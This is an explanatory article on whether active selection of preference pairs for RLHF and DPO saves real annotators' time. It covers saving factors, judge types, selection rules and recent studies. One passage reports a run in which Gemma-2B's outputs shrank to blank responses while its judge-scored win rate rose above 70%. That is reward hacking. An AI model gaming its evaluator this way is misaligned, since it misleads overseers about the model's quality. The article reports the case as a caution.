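# Do label savings from active preference selection survive real human annotators?

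## How preference data is collected and where people's time goes

Preference data records which of two AI outputs people judged to be better. Developers of language models collect it because much of what they want from an answer, such as a helpful tone or due caution, can't be checked against an answer key, and because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. The people who make these judgements, called annotators, include crowd workers, contractors and subject specialists, and their working hours account for a large part of the data's cost.

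Active preference selection aims to reduce the number of judgements needed. An algorithm picks the comparisons that should teach the model most, and annotators label only those. Published label savings range from 50% to 90%. Most of these figures come from experiments in which a model did the labelling, so they don't measure savings in annotators' time.

### From one choice to a trained model

A preference label is a judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt (the user's request) is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), includes a typical comparison. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One response names Jacob Zuma, and the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a recent source, since political positions change. The annotator preferred the second response.

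Thousands of such labels go into training a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward. The number means little by itself. What matters is the gap between two responses, which the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns into the probability that a person will prefer response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

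Here rA and rB are the two rewards. If A's reward is 1.5 and B's is 0.5, the gap is 1 and the probability is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and equal rewards give 50%. Rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%, because the formula uses only the gap.

Training adjusts the rewards to make annotators' choices more probable, and more surprising choices cause larger adjustments. Suppose the reward model predicts a 73% chance that an annotator will prefer response A to response B. The training signal on the gap between their rewards is proportional to 27% if the annotator picks A and 73% if they pick B. Active selection is meant to avoid collecting labels that confirm, say, a 99% prediction, because they change almost nothing but still require someone to read both responses.

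*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used reward models of this kind to train simulated robots and players of Atari games. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the approach to GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example responses, and the model learned to follow instructions by imitating these examples. The contractors then ranked model outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and those rankings were used to train the reward model. The language model was then trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. This sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

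Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model, because Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the rewards can be computed from the language model itself. DPO divides the probability that the model in training gives to a response by the probability that a frozen reference copy gives to the same response, then multiplies the logarithm of that ratio by a constant. The result can replace rA or rB in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the model can train directly on the labels, without reinforcement learning. DPO saves computation and engineering, but people still have to compare responses, so the question of annotators' time is the same for both methods.

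### One round of active selection

The simplest way to decide what annotators see is to draw items at random from a pool. Active selection uses a model to choose them instead. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Strubell and Hovy, 2022) describes the usual loop: train a model on a small starting set of labels, use it to pick the next items from the pool, have people label them, retrain on the enlarged set, and repeat until a stopping rule applies.

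For language models, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper, set out a version with easily separable steps:

1. For each of 64 prompts, the current language model generates sixteen responses, which makes 120 possible pairs per prompt.
2. A reward model with 100 slightly different output layers (an ensemble) predicts, for every pair, how probable it is that a person would prefer one response to the other. The variance of the 100 predictions is the pair's score.
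3. For each prompt, the algorithm chooses the pair with the highest score.
4. The 64 chosen pairs go out for labelling.
5. The new labels update the reward model, the reward model's scores update the language model, and the next 64 prompts begin.

The selection rule is the formula that ranks the candidates, which here is the variance. The team also ran a version that used a simpler reward model and drew two of the sixteen responses at random.

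In one of their examples, the prompt asks whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and choosing between those would teach the model nothing about sentiment. The pair with the highest variance is "positive" and "Neutral.", so a choice there would show which sentiment the annotator thinks is correct.

Selection of this kind has been used since RLHF was first applied to deep networks. Christiano and colleagues sent contractors the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most, and reported that this made performance worse in some tasks. A selection rule is a guess about which labels will be useful, and it has to do better than random selection to be worth using.

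### Why half the labels may not mean half the cost

The saving factor s is the number of labels random selection takes to reach a given model quality, divided by the number active selection takes to reach the same quality. Each labelled item counts as one label, however many people voted on it. If random selection takes 10,000 labels and active selection takes 5,000, s is 2.

Some headline figures are not saving factors in this sense. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports comparable or better results with as little as one sixth of the data, measured against "static baselines". Asghari's team used fewer than 20,000 labels to match a system trained on 200,000, but that system collected all its labels from the original model before training began. Part of the tenfold gain therefore comes from updating the model during label collection, which a project could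 also do with random pairs.

Even a sound value of s is a ratio of labels, not of hours. If a random comparison takes five minutes, 10,000 of them take 833 hours. Halving the number of comparisons reduces the total to 417 hours only if each chosen comparison also takes five minutes, needs no extra votes and takes no time to choose. According to Zhang and colleagues, most research on active learning assumes that every label costs the same, although the method tends to pick difficult and ambiguous items that may take more effort. They consider actual annotation time probably the best measure of cost. An experiment with a simulated judge, a model that labels in place of people, can estimate s for that judge, but it can't show how long people would take or how often they would disagree.

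The time ratio, k, is the average time an annotator spends judging a chosen item, divided by the average for a random item. At k = 1.5, the 5,000 chosen comparisons take 625 hours, and the saving in annotator time falls from a half to a quarter; at k = 2, there is no saving.

Active selection could put k above or below 1, depending on the selection rule. Longer responses could raise k. In a second example from Asghari and colleagues, about a reading passage on gold hoarding, the lowest-variance pair consists of two nearly identical sentences of about 30 words, while both responses in the highest-variance pair are more than three times as long. The team picked that example to show an extreme, so it is only a hint, but longer texts do take longer to read. Near-ties could also raise k. Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that pairs with almost equal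 rewards are the most ambiguous and therefore the most informative to ask about, and a person may well hesitate over them. The two new rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback* instead select pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, which annotators might settle faster than random pairs.

Many projects ask more than one person to judge an item and buy another vote when the answers conflict. The vote ratio, m, is the number of judgements bought per actively selected item divided by the number bought per randomly selected item. Annotators often disagree even without active selection. In the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues found that their training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

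How far m can rise depends on the voting policy. Suppose a project asks two people about every pair and a third when they split. At 72.6% agreement, a random pair takes 2.27 votes on average. If selection picked only pairs that divide opinion evenly, two people would split half the time, so the average would be 2.5 votes and m would be 1.1. If a project instead takes one vote on random pairs and three on chosen ones, m is 3. With one vote on every pair, m is exactly 1, but the disagreement stays in the data as noise and may lower s.

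The extra fixed cost, f, is the added cost of choosing the items, as a share of the labelling cost under random selection. It covers computing, engineers' time and any paid waiting. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that one cycle of selection and training took 180.93 seconds with active selection, about 20 times as long as the 8.95 seconds with random selection, and that active selection gave no consistent gain. The labels came from models, so there were no wages to compare with the computing cost.

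With human annotators, the same overhead can look small. If the graphics processor rents for $4 an hour (an assumed price), the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents per cycle. Idle annotators cost more. Zhang and colleagues list waiting time between rounds among the hidden costs of active learning. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) paid their experts an average of $31 an hour in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*. At that rate, a 172-second wait costs $1.48 per annotator. Larger batches, or a queue of pairs chosen in advance, would remove most of that cost.

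Modest values of the four quantities are enough to use up most of a saving. The table applies invented values of all four to the example of 10,000 random labels. The last row converts the cost of selection into hours of annotators' pay.

| Step | Value | Running total in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection, five minutes per label | – | 833 |
| Half as many labels | s = 2 | 417 |
| Each judgement takes half as long again | k = 1.5 | 625 |
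| A tenth more votes per item | m = 1.1 | 688 |
| Selection costs 5% of the original labelling bill | f = 0.05 | 729 |

The project has halved its labels and cut its costs by an eighth.

### Longer outputs, slower comparisons

In 2017 such leaks would have cost very little. Christiano's contractors compared video clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds to answer the average query, so an hour of paid time produced roughly 700 to 1,200 comparisons. Each experiment with human feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

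Text takes longer to compare. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) recorded 419 seconds for a plain choice between two long responses to a question about a document. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators rated pairs of 450-word stories on six dimensions, at a median of 5.2 minutes per pair. Individual medians ranged from 108 to 418 seconds, so labeling cost can depend as much on who annotates an item as on which item it is.

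Comparing professional work takes even longer. Hwang's experts needed 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three research reports. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks from 44 occupations. People from the relevant occupation compared finished pieces of work, and each comparison took over an hour on average. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), engineers with at least three years' experience averaged 68 minutes per case when they compared plans and code for testing AI agents. These figures do not form a single trend, because the tasks differ in more than length and some annotators also wrote justifications or gave several ratings. Still, annotators now make about one comparison an hour when the output is a substantial piece of work, down from the hundreds an hour they once made on simpler outputs.

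Most of that hour seems to go on reading and weighing the outputs rather than recording a verdict. When CH-Wang and colleagues also asked annotators to highlight the passages they liked and disliked and tick reasons for each, the full procedure took 455 seconds, only 9% more than the choice alone. Ouyang's team took advantage of this by showing annotators four to nine responses at once, which yielded 6 to 36 comparisons per sitting, though closely related ones. Scoring outputs instead of comparing them does not seem to help. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people who compared outputs recovered known differences in quality more accurately than people who scored them against expert-written rubrics, and took less time.

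Experts also disagree with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues measured 71% agreement between their graders, and Hwang and colleagues measured 55% on the research reports. Asghari and colleagues expect responses to become too complex for people to compare unaided, and suggest that AI systems help frame the comparison.

A thousand rankings of research reports, at 45 to 50 minutes each and $31 an hour, take 750 to 833 hours and cost roughly $23,000 to $26,000. Halving that work would save about 400 hours of expert time, which is why the claimed savings are attractive. By the same arithmetic, f matters little as long as nobody is paid to wait, and the outcome depends mostly on s, k and m.

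## Reading a saving claimed from a simulated judge

Researchers rely on simulated judges because a fair comparison of selection rules takes many judgements. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) compared four ways of choosing pairs on two tasks and repeated every run nine times. That took about 46,000 labels for training and 295,000 judgements for testing. At one minute per judgement, this would have taken people about 5,700 hours. The team considered human judges impractical and used GPT-4.

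Whether a project with human annotators could expect the same saving this team found depends on how the simulated judge chooses between two responses and what the experiment compared active selection with.

### What each kind of judge leaves out

An experimenter who uses a reward model as a judge has to decide how to turn its scores into choices. The simplest policy is to always pick the response with the higher score. If two responses score 1.01 and 1.00, this judge picks the first every time, whereas the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that annotators would pick it 50.25% of the time. A selection rule that favours near-ties therefore gets noise-free labels on pairs where people's answers would be close to random. Like every simulated judge, this one leaves out annotators' time and tiredness, but it also leaves out all disagreement.

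The alternative is to turn the two scores into a probability and draw the choice at random, so that close pairs get mixed labels. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) did this, using a reward model based on Google's Gemini Pro as the judge. The judge was fitted to Anthropic's datasets of human preferences and predicted about 75% of held-out human choices correctly. When it labelled the same pair twice, the two labels matched about 62% of the time on average, compared with 50% for coin flips. If 75% of annotators prefer the same response in a pair, two annotators chosen at random would agree 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%, of the time. OpenAI's training labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, though on different prompts from the judge's, so they were if anything more consistent.

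Dwaracherla and colleagues interpret the noise mainly as disagreement between annotators, since they think one person would rarely answer the same question in two ways. A saving factor measured with this judge therefore already allows for some disagreement. But the noise follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and the reward model being trained correctly assumes that formula. Real annotators' choices may not fit it, because annotators may want different things from an answer or make mistakes when they are tired and skim a long one.

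A language model can also act as the judge if it is told what to look for. Muldrew and colleagues tested two candidates by asking each to judge 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 gave the same answer more than 90% of the time and GPT-3.5 only about 60%, so they chose GPT-4. A consistent judge makes an experiment cheaper to run but is less like a group of human annotators.

Language models can also differ from people in a consistent direction, which repeated judgments don't average out. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), a GPT-5.4 judge assessed suggestions for improving user interfaces. It was too generous at first, with a false positive rate of 0.43. After the researchers instructed it to be conservative, its agreement with the majority of human votes rose from 0.40 to 0.48, compared with 0.724 among human experts (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is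 chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Stored human labels are a borderline case. In a replay study, the experimenter takes a dataset that people have already labelled, hides the labels and reveals each one when the algorithm selects that item. The labels come from people, but the dataset may lack some of the items they found hard to judge. Margatina and Aletras (2023), in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*, note that dataset builders often collect several labels per item and discard the items on which people disagreed. The algorithm then can't select those items. Stored labels also cover only the responses in the dataset. Muldrew's team ruled them out because their method needed labels on new responses from the latest version of the model.

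| Judge | Answer when asked twice about one pair | Human costs left out |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, higher score wins | Always the same | Time, tiredness, all disagreement |
| Reward model, choice drawn at random | Varies, most of all on near-ties | Time, tiredness, the price of extra votes |
| Language model | Usually the same, if the model is a strong one | Time, tiredness, most disagreement between people |
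| Stored human labels | The recorded answer | Time, unless someone logged it; disagreement, if someone removed it |

### Whether simulation flatters active selection

None of the four kinds measures k unless the dataset includes times. Margatina and Aletras give a reason to expect k to be above 1: items that are hard for a model are often hard for people too.

They see arguments in both directions for s itself. Research datasets tend to be cleaner and more uniform than raw data, so a random sample already covers most of what the dataset contains, and a selection rule has little room to do better. Some datasets instead contain garbled or mislabelled items. Rules based on model uncertainty tend to pick those items, while staff on a real project might throw them out. Both effects would make active selection look worse in simulation than in use.

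Other common practices in simulations would make active selection look better than it is. Researchers usually begin with a balanced starting set, which they can draw only because they already have the labels. They also tend to ignore changes in the data over time and the chance that a different model will later have to learn from the same labels. Margatina and Aletras lean towards the view that simulation understates the benefit of active selection, but they present this as a hypothesis.

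Their argument concerns fixed, labelled datasets and carries over only partly to preference labels, because nobody has cleaned the pool beforehand when a language model writes new responses for each comparison. Their concern about later models still applies in full. They cite Lowell and colleagues (2019), who found that a model could learn more from a random sample than from items chosen for a different type of model. Datasets tend to outlast models, so a project that reuses its labels may get less from them than s suggests.

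A real annotation project also gets only one attempt. A team can retrain a poor model, but once it has spent its annotation budget, "there is no going back" (Margatina and Aletras). Researchers with a simulated judge can try many selection methods and report which did best. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) used open reward models as annotators and compared eight methods on two datasets and three language models. Two methods from classical experimental design did best, and the others gave less stable results. A team that has to pick one method in advance should expect a smaller saving than the best of the eight achieved.

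### Early results, from no gain to tenfold

In 2022, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found that choosing comparisons for language reward models by the disagreement within an ensemble did no better than choosing at random. They suspected that the ensemble's members, all fine-tuned from one language model, were too alike for their disagreement to be a good measure of uncertainty.

Two years later, Muldrew's team reported a gain with a different approach. Their most successful rules favoured pairs for which the model in training predicted a large difference in reward. One version first selected the prompts for which the model's responses were least predictable. The team reasoned that a confident but wrong prediction causes a large correction, and the chosen pairs did include many confident mistakes. They trained two models of about 0.8 billion parameters with DPO, one to continue film reviews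 in a positive tone and one to summarise Reddit posts, and added 128 GPT-4 labels per round.

They measured quality by win rate, the share of test prompts on which the judge prefers the trained model's response to a reference response. For film reviews, the reference was a response from the model before training:

| Labels | Random selection | Large predicted difference | Unpredictable prompts, then large difference |
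|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% |
| 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| 512 | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |

Each row shows what selection adds for a fixed number of labels, and here it adds at most 6 points. Muldrew and colleagues report an average improvement of 1% to 6% across their experiments. Estimating s requires comparing different rows. The combined rule reached 89% with 512 labels, while random selection reached only 88% with 768, so s was at least 1.5 at that level of quality. There was no clear difference after the first 128 labels, when the model had not yet learned anything about GPT-4's preferences.

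A saving factor derived this way can be fragile when extra random labels barely improve the model, because a tiny difference in quality then translates into a large difference in labels. On the summaries, random selection won 55% of comparisons against human-written summaries with 256 labels and 56% with 512. The rule that favoured large differences reached 56% with 256 labels, which would make s equal to 2. But each win rate had a standard error of about one point, as large as the difference between them.

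Dwaracherla and colleagues found a much larger gain in the same year. For each prompt, Google's small Gemini Nano model wrote 100 responses, and a selection rule picked two of them for the simulated judge to compare. In the baseline, the judge compared two responses sampled from Nano without selection. Nano never changed, so updates to the language model can't explain the difference. The best rule needed about a tenth as many labels to reach the win rate that random pairs reached with 30,000, so the tenfold figure here is an estimate of s.

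That rule selected two responses that each had some chance of being the best of the hundred. This suited the test, in which the judge compared an ordinary response from Nano with whichever of 100 new responses the trained reward model scored highest. Learning about weaker responses therefore helped little. A rule that chose the pair with the most uncertain outcome did very well early on and then fell far behind. So s depended on the rule and on how long labelling continued, even with the same judge and pool.

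### The tenfold gain of 2026

Several of the same researchers scaled up the approach in March 2026. Asghari and colleagues trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts from an internal Google collection, which covered writing, coding, summarising, mathematics and other tasks. The judge, a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, sampled its choices from the Bradley-Terry probabilities. It also scored the results on 1,000 further prompts.

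The experiment compared four ways of training:

- Offline training collected all its labels on responses from the original model, then trained a reward model, then trained the language model.
- Periodic training started this process again after every 25,600 labels, each time collecting new labels on responses from the latest model.
- Online training updated both models after every 64 labels and used random pairs.
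- Online training with active selection kept that schedule but chose the pairs on which the reward model's 100 output layers disagreed most.

The tenfold gain, fewer than 20,000 labels against 200,000, is a gain over offline training. Only the gap between the two online methods measures selection. Let N be the number of labels that online training with random pairs would need for the same win rate. The gain then splits into two factors:

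200,000 / 20,000 = (200,000 / N) × (N / 20,000)

The factor N / 20,000 is s, and the other factor is the benefit of updating the models during collection. If N were 100,000, selection would have cut the labels fivefold. If N were 25,000, s would be only 1.25, and a project that showed its annotators random pairs but still updated its models could get nearly all of the gain.

Asghari and colleagues plot the win rates of all four methods but give a number only for the total gain. According to *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a review in the newsletter The Weekly Salt, the plot shows that periodic and plain online training helped but didn't close the gap. So with this judge, s was above 1 but below the headline figure. Asghari and colleagues also say that earlier studies of active exploration, on narrower sets of prompts, reported gains of two to five times.

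The comparison between the two online methods looks fair. Both use the same prompts and almost the same updates. Both also add a small positive constant (the team's "affirmative nudge") to the training signal, because earlier online methods had improved for a while and then collapsed. The extra output layers increase the number of parameters by well under 5%, and a larger output layer alone did not help the other methods. The ensemble also includes 100 random networks that training never changes, a standard way to keep its members from becoming too alike. Gleave and Irving had suspected that their own ensemble had this weakness.

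The paper's 1,000-fold gain is an extrapolation. The team fitted a curve to the win rates of offline training and another to those of active online training, both of this form:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here w is the win rate, n is the number of labels, and a and b are fitted constants. When the team extrapolated the two curves, a million labels with active selection matched a billion labels offline. A billion is 5,000 times the 200,000 training prompts in the experiment.

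A small error in the fit would change the projected gain a lot. b has to be about 2.2 times as large for the active method as for offline training for the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million. If the true ratio were 2.0, the gain at a million labels would be 500. The baseline is also offline training, so even a correct projection would not be a value of s.

Human annotators would also slow the schedule. At 64 labels per update, 20,000 labels take 313 rounds, and each round lasts until the slowest annotator has finished. A simulated judge answers almost at once, so frequent updates cause little waiting for labels. Shen and colleagues tried batches of 125 to 1,000 labels and found that their two best methods did better with small ones. A project that enlarges its batches to keep annotators busy may therefore lose part of the published saving.

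### No consistent gain over random pairs

In April 2026, Oh and colleagues compared active selection with online training on random pairs. They adapted the Muldrew team's combined rule, which first picks the prompts with the least predictable responses and then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. They used it to train four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with DPO (Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B). The tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with 10,000 examples for each.

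The researchers varied the judge, using a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork), one built for safety (Beaver) and three sizes of GPT-5. They ran each combination of model and judge three times. On harmlessness, active and random selection each had the higher average win rate in six of the twelve combinations. On general instructions, random selection led in six of nine.

Active selection compared least well with random selection under the GPT-5 judges, which the team treated as its highest-quality supervision. Random selection led in all six comparisons using these judges on those two tasks, by 3 to 19 points. When the full GPT-5 model judged general instructions, the model trained on random pairs won 54.7% of comparisons against its own starting point, while the model trained on actively selected pairs won 49.0%, so those labels produced no improvement.

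Oh's team also ran the trained models on seven standard benchmarks, because a model's win rate with the judge can rise while the model gets worse. In one run with Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were blank, yet the win rate had risen from 50% to more than 70%. A human annotator would have noticed the blank answers. If the judge that provides the labels is also the only measure of quality, researchers can report a label saving for an unusable model.

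Active selection prevented some of these collapses. When Gemma-2B trained for harmlessness on random pairs, its benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with the Beaver judge and 12.4 points with DeBERTa. With actively selected pairs, it changed by less than half a point with either judge. The averages for random pairs combine runs that collapsed with runs that did not.

This stability did not extend to general instructions. With the Skywork judge, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points on average under both methods. With DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points when it trained on chosen pairs and gained 1.1 when it trained on random ones. Each combination had only three runs, so one collapsed run can shift the average by that much. Oh and colleagues call the extra stability a niche benefit that hardly justifies the twentyfold increase in computing time per cycle.

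They also acknowledge that they tested one selection rule on two public datasets, with models of up to 7 billion parameters, and they leave open what would happen with models of 70 billion or more. Their study is good evidence against relying on that rule by default, but much weaker evidence against active selection in general.

### How both results can hold

The tenfold saving is measured against offline training, so it isn't directly comparable to Oh's finding of no saving. The comparable DeepMind figure is s, which is unstated, so the two studies disagree about whether selection gives any gain.

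The selection rules explain part of what remains, because they favour very different pairs. DeepMind's rule selects pairs on which many versions of the reward model disagree. Oh's rule selects pairs on which a single model predicts a clear winner, so the labels are very informative only if those predictions are often wrong. Muldrew's models were small and had been trained on at most 768 labels, so they made many confident mistakes. A model with a better starting point probably makes fewer. Another explanation, from Oh's team, is that a modern model's own responses are already varied and relevant enough for it to learn plenty from random pairs.

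Oh's rule also discards prompts, whereas DeepMind's takes one pair from every prompt. Active and random selection therefore cover the same topics in the DeepMind experiment. In Oh's experiment, active selection concentrates on prompts that make the model's responses unpredictable, and the model may train on less of everything else. Asghari and colleagues list prompt selection as future work.

The training methods differ as well. DeepMind trained a separate reward model with a built-in measure of its uncertainty. Oh's team used DPO, which uses the language model's own probabilities both to learn and to decide what to ask. Asghari's team also tried online training without a reward model and found that it performed worse than their main method, even with random pairs.

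Scale may matter too. DeepMind had twenty times as many training prompts as Oh's team had for each task, and in both DeepMind papers the advantage of selection over each paper's baseline grew with the number of labels. Neither 2026 study varied these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

The choice of baseline has the most immediate consequences for a project that pays human annotators. A team that already updates its model during collection should not expect close to a tenfold saving from adding selection. If a team still trains offline, it can get part of that saving just by updating the model during collection, with k and m still at 1.

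### A checklist for the next paper

Before a published saving goes into a budget, these points are worth checking:

1. Who gave the labels? An abstract may not settle it. Ji, He and Gu, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, report matching DPO with "about half of queries for human preference", and that wording would fit a simulated judge as well as human annotators.
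2. Did random selection get the same prompts, the same source of responses and the same update schedule? If not, the figure isn't s.
3. Does the paper compare numbers of labels at equal quality, as s requires, or only quality at equal numbers of labels?
4. How much did repeated runs differ? If the spread is as large as the gain, a cautious budget uses s = 1.
5. Did anything other than the labelling judge confirm the improvement, such as benchmarks, a different judge or people?
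6. Which figures did the experiment measure, and which come from a fitted curve?
7. How many labels arrived between updates, and could human annotators keep to that schedule without waiting?
8. Are the chosen items public? Margatina and Aletras urge researchers to release them. A team that has them can time its own annotators on 50 chosen pairs and 50 random ones, and get a first rough estimate of k for a few hours' pay.

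## Which selection rules pick hard comparisons and which pick easy ones

A reward model's prediction about a comparison can be uncertain for two reasons. The model may not have learned yet what people prefer (model uncertainty), which more labels would fix, or people may be torn or disagree with each other (intrinsic ambiguity), which no number of labels would resolve. Ambiguous pairs are the ones likely to raise the time ratio k or the vote ratio m, so an annotation budget depends partly on which kind of uncertainty the selection rule responds to.

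### Five rules

Suppose each model in an ensemble predicts the probability that a person will prefer the first response in a pair to the second. Let p be one model's prediction and p̄ the average over all the models. Two of the rules use entropy, which measures how unpredictable a choice is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 0.29 bits when p is 0.95, and 0 when the choice is certain. With r1 and r2 as the predicted rewards of the two responses, the main rules are:

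- Predictive entropy picks the pair with the highest H(p̄). The average prediction gives the least idea of which response will win.
- Smallest predicted margin picks the pair with the lowest |r1 − r2|, the closest thing to a tie.
- Variance across an ensemble picks the pair with the highest average of (p − p̄)², where the models disagree most about the probability.
- Mutual information, also called information gain, picks the pair with the highest H(p̄) minus the average of H(p). It takes the total doubt about the answer and subtracts the doubt that would remain if one knew which model was right.
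- Largest predicted gap picks the pair with the highest |r1 − r2|, where one response looks much better.

With a single model, the first two rules rank pairs in the same order, because entropy falls as the gap in reward grows. Variance and mutual information need several models, because with only one, both are zero for every pair.

### Two pairs with the same entropy

The four models in an ensemble might all predict 0.5 for pair A but split on pair B, with two predicting 0.95 and two predicting 0.05. The average prediction is 0.5 for both pairs, so both have an entropy of 1 bit. For pair A, each model's own prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0. For pair B, each model's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits.

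Pair C, for which all four models predict 0.95, shows what the largest-gap rule does:

| | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 |
| Predictive entropy (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Gap between average rewards | 0 | 0 | 2.94 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

All four models predict that people will be split over pair A. For pair B, each model predicts that nearly everyone will choose the same response, but the models differ on which one. This could happen if one response is brief and the other thorough, and the labels so far fit a preference for either brevity or detail. If any of the four models is right, annotators will probably find B easy. Pair C should be easy too, but its label will probably confirm what the models already predict.

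Variance and mutual information select B, and the largest-gap rule selects C. Entropy and the smallest-margin rule rank A and B equally. A project with only one of the four models would do worse under the smallest-margin rule, because that model would predict a gap of 2.94 for pair B and the rule would choose A.

The difference grows as labels come in. If the four models start out equally likely to be right and an annotator picks the first response in pair B, the chance that one of the two models predicting 0.95 is right rises from 50% to 95%. The entropy of B falls to 0.45 bits and its mutual information to 0.17. A label on pair A fits all four models equally well, so it leaves their probabilities unchanged, and A still has an entropy of 1 bit. An entropy rule would therefore pick A next. As training resolves pairs like B, the rule increasingly selects intrinsically ambiguous pairs like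 A.

Near-ties can also use up a large labeling budget. If the true gap in reward is 0.1, people prefer the better response 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,500 votes to distinguish that from an even split with 95% confidence. Zhao and Jun have a reason to label such pairs, since they want a reward model that predicts the preferred response correctly for every pair in the pool. If the goal is a better language model, it may not matter which of two nearly equal responses wins. Zhao and Jun's practical rule is a compromise that scores each pair by the width of the confidence interval around the predicted gap, minus the size of the gap, so a near-tie moves down the ranking as its interval narrows.

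A prediction of 0.5 can also describe two situations that none of the five formulas distinguishes. Each annotator may hesitate, which would raise k. Alternatively, half of them may firmly prefer a blunt answer and half a gentle one. They may then choose quickly, but m would rise if the project buys tie-break votes.

### What an ensemble picked

Asghari and colleagues printed the highest- and lowest-variance pairs for two prompts. As the example of pair B suggests, the variance rule picked an easy comparison on the sentiment question. A person could probably choose between "positive" and "neutral" at a glance.

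For the other prompt, the reading question about gold hoarding, the lowest-variance pair is two nearly identical sentences, which give annotators almost no basis for a choice. Whether they picked at random or searched for a difference, their votes would probably split almost evenly. Random selection includes some near-duplicates like these, so a rule that avoids them could improve agreement.

The highest-variance pair for that prompt isn't obviously easy to judge, though. Both responses reach the same conclusion as the two near-duplicates, but one supports it with three bullet points of background and the other quotes and paraphrases parts of the article. To choose between them, an annotator would have to check both explanations against the passage and decide how much the support matters when the conclusion is the same.

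Asghari's team produced these examples with the initial reward model, before it had been trained on any preference labels. Its output layers still had random weights, so the variance probably reflected how differently the underlying language model represented the two responses. The examples show that the rule avoids near-duplicates from the start, but not whether it avoids ambiguous pairs later, when its choices depend on what the ensemble has learned about people's preferences.

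### Small margins in one study, large gaps in another

*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) compared selecting pairs with small margins, with large margins and at random. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, giving 28 possible pairs. The judge was PairRM, a reward model whose verdicts the team treated as the truth. GPT-4 served as a second evaluator of the trained models.

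Pairs with small margins did best, followed by random pairs and then pairs with large margins. The order was the same when the team took one random pair per prompt and selected among prompts instead. In that version, a model trained on the 15,000 pairs with the smallest margins got significantly worse when the team added the remaining 5,000. Starting with the 15,000 largest-margin pairs and adding the remaining 5,000 improved the model significantly.

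Melikidze and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2026. Their pool contained responses from 30 models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. The judge, Qwen 3 235B, scored each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average won. Their first rule, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the largest gap under optimistic assumptions about one response and pessimistic assumptions about the other. Their second, DRTS, draws a plausible reward for every response and picks the response with the highest, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest.

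The team trained a language model with DPO on each set of pairs and tested it on four benchmarks. Separately, they trained a reward model and tested it on RewardBench 2. The table shows how much each rule improved on the starting model, along with the average difference between the judge's scores for the two responses in a pair:

| Rule | Average score gap in chosen pairs | Gain on four benchmarks | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
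|---|---|---|---|
| DRTS (large gap) | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB (large gap) | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Random | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax (widest range of predictions) | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
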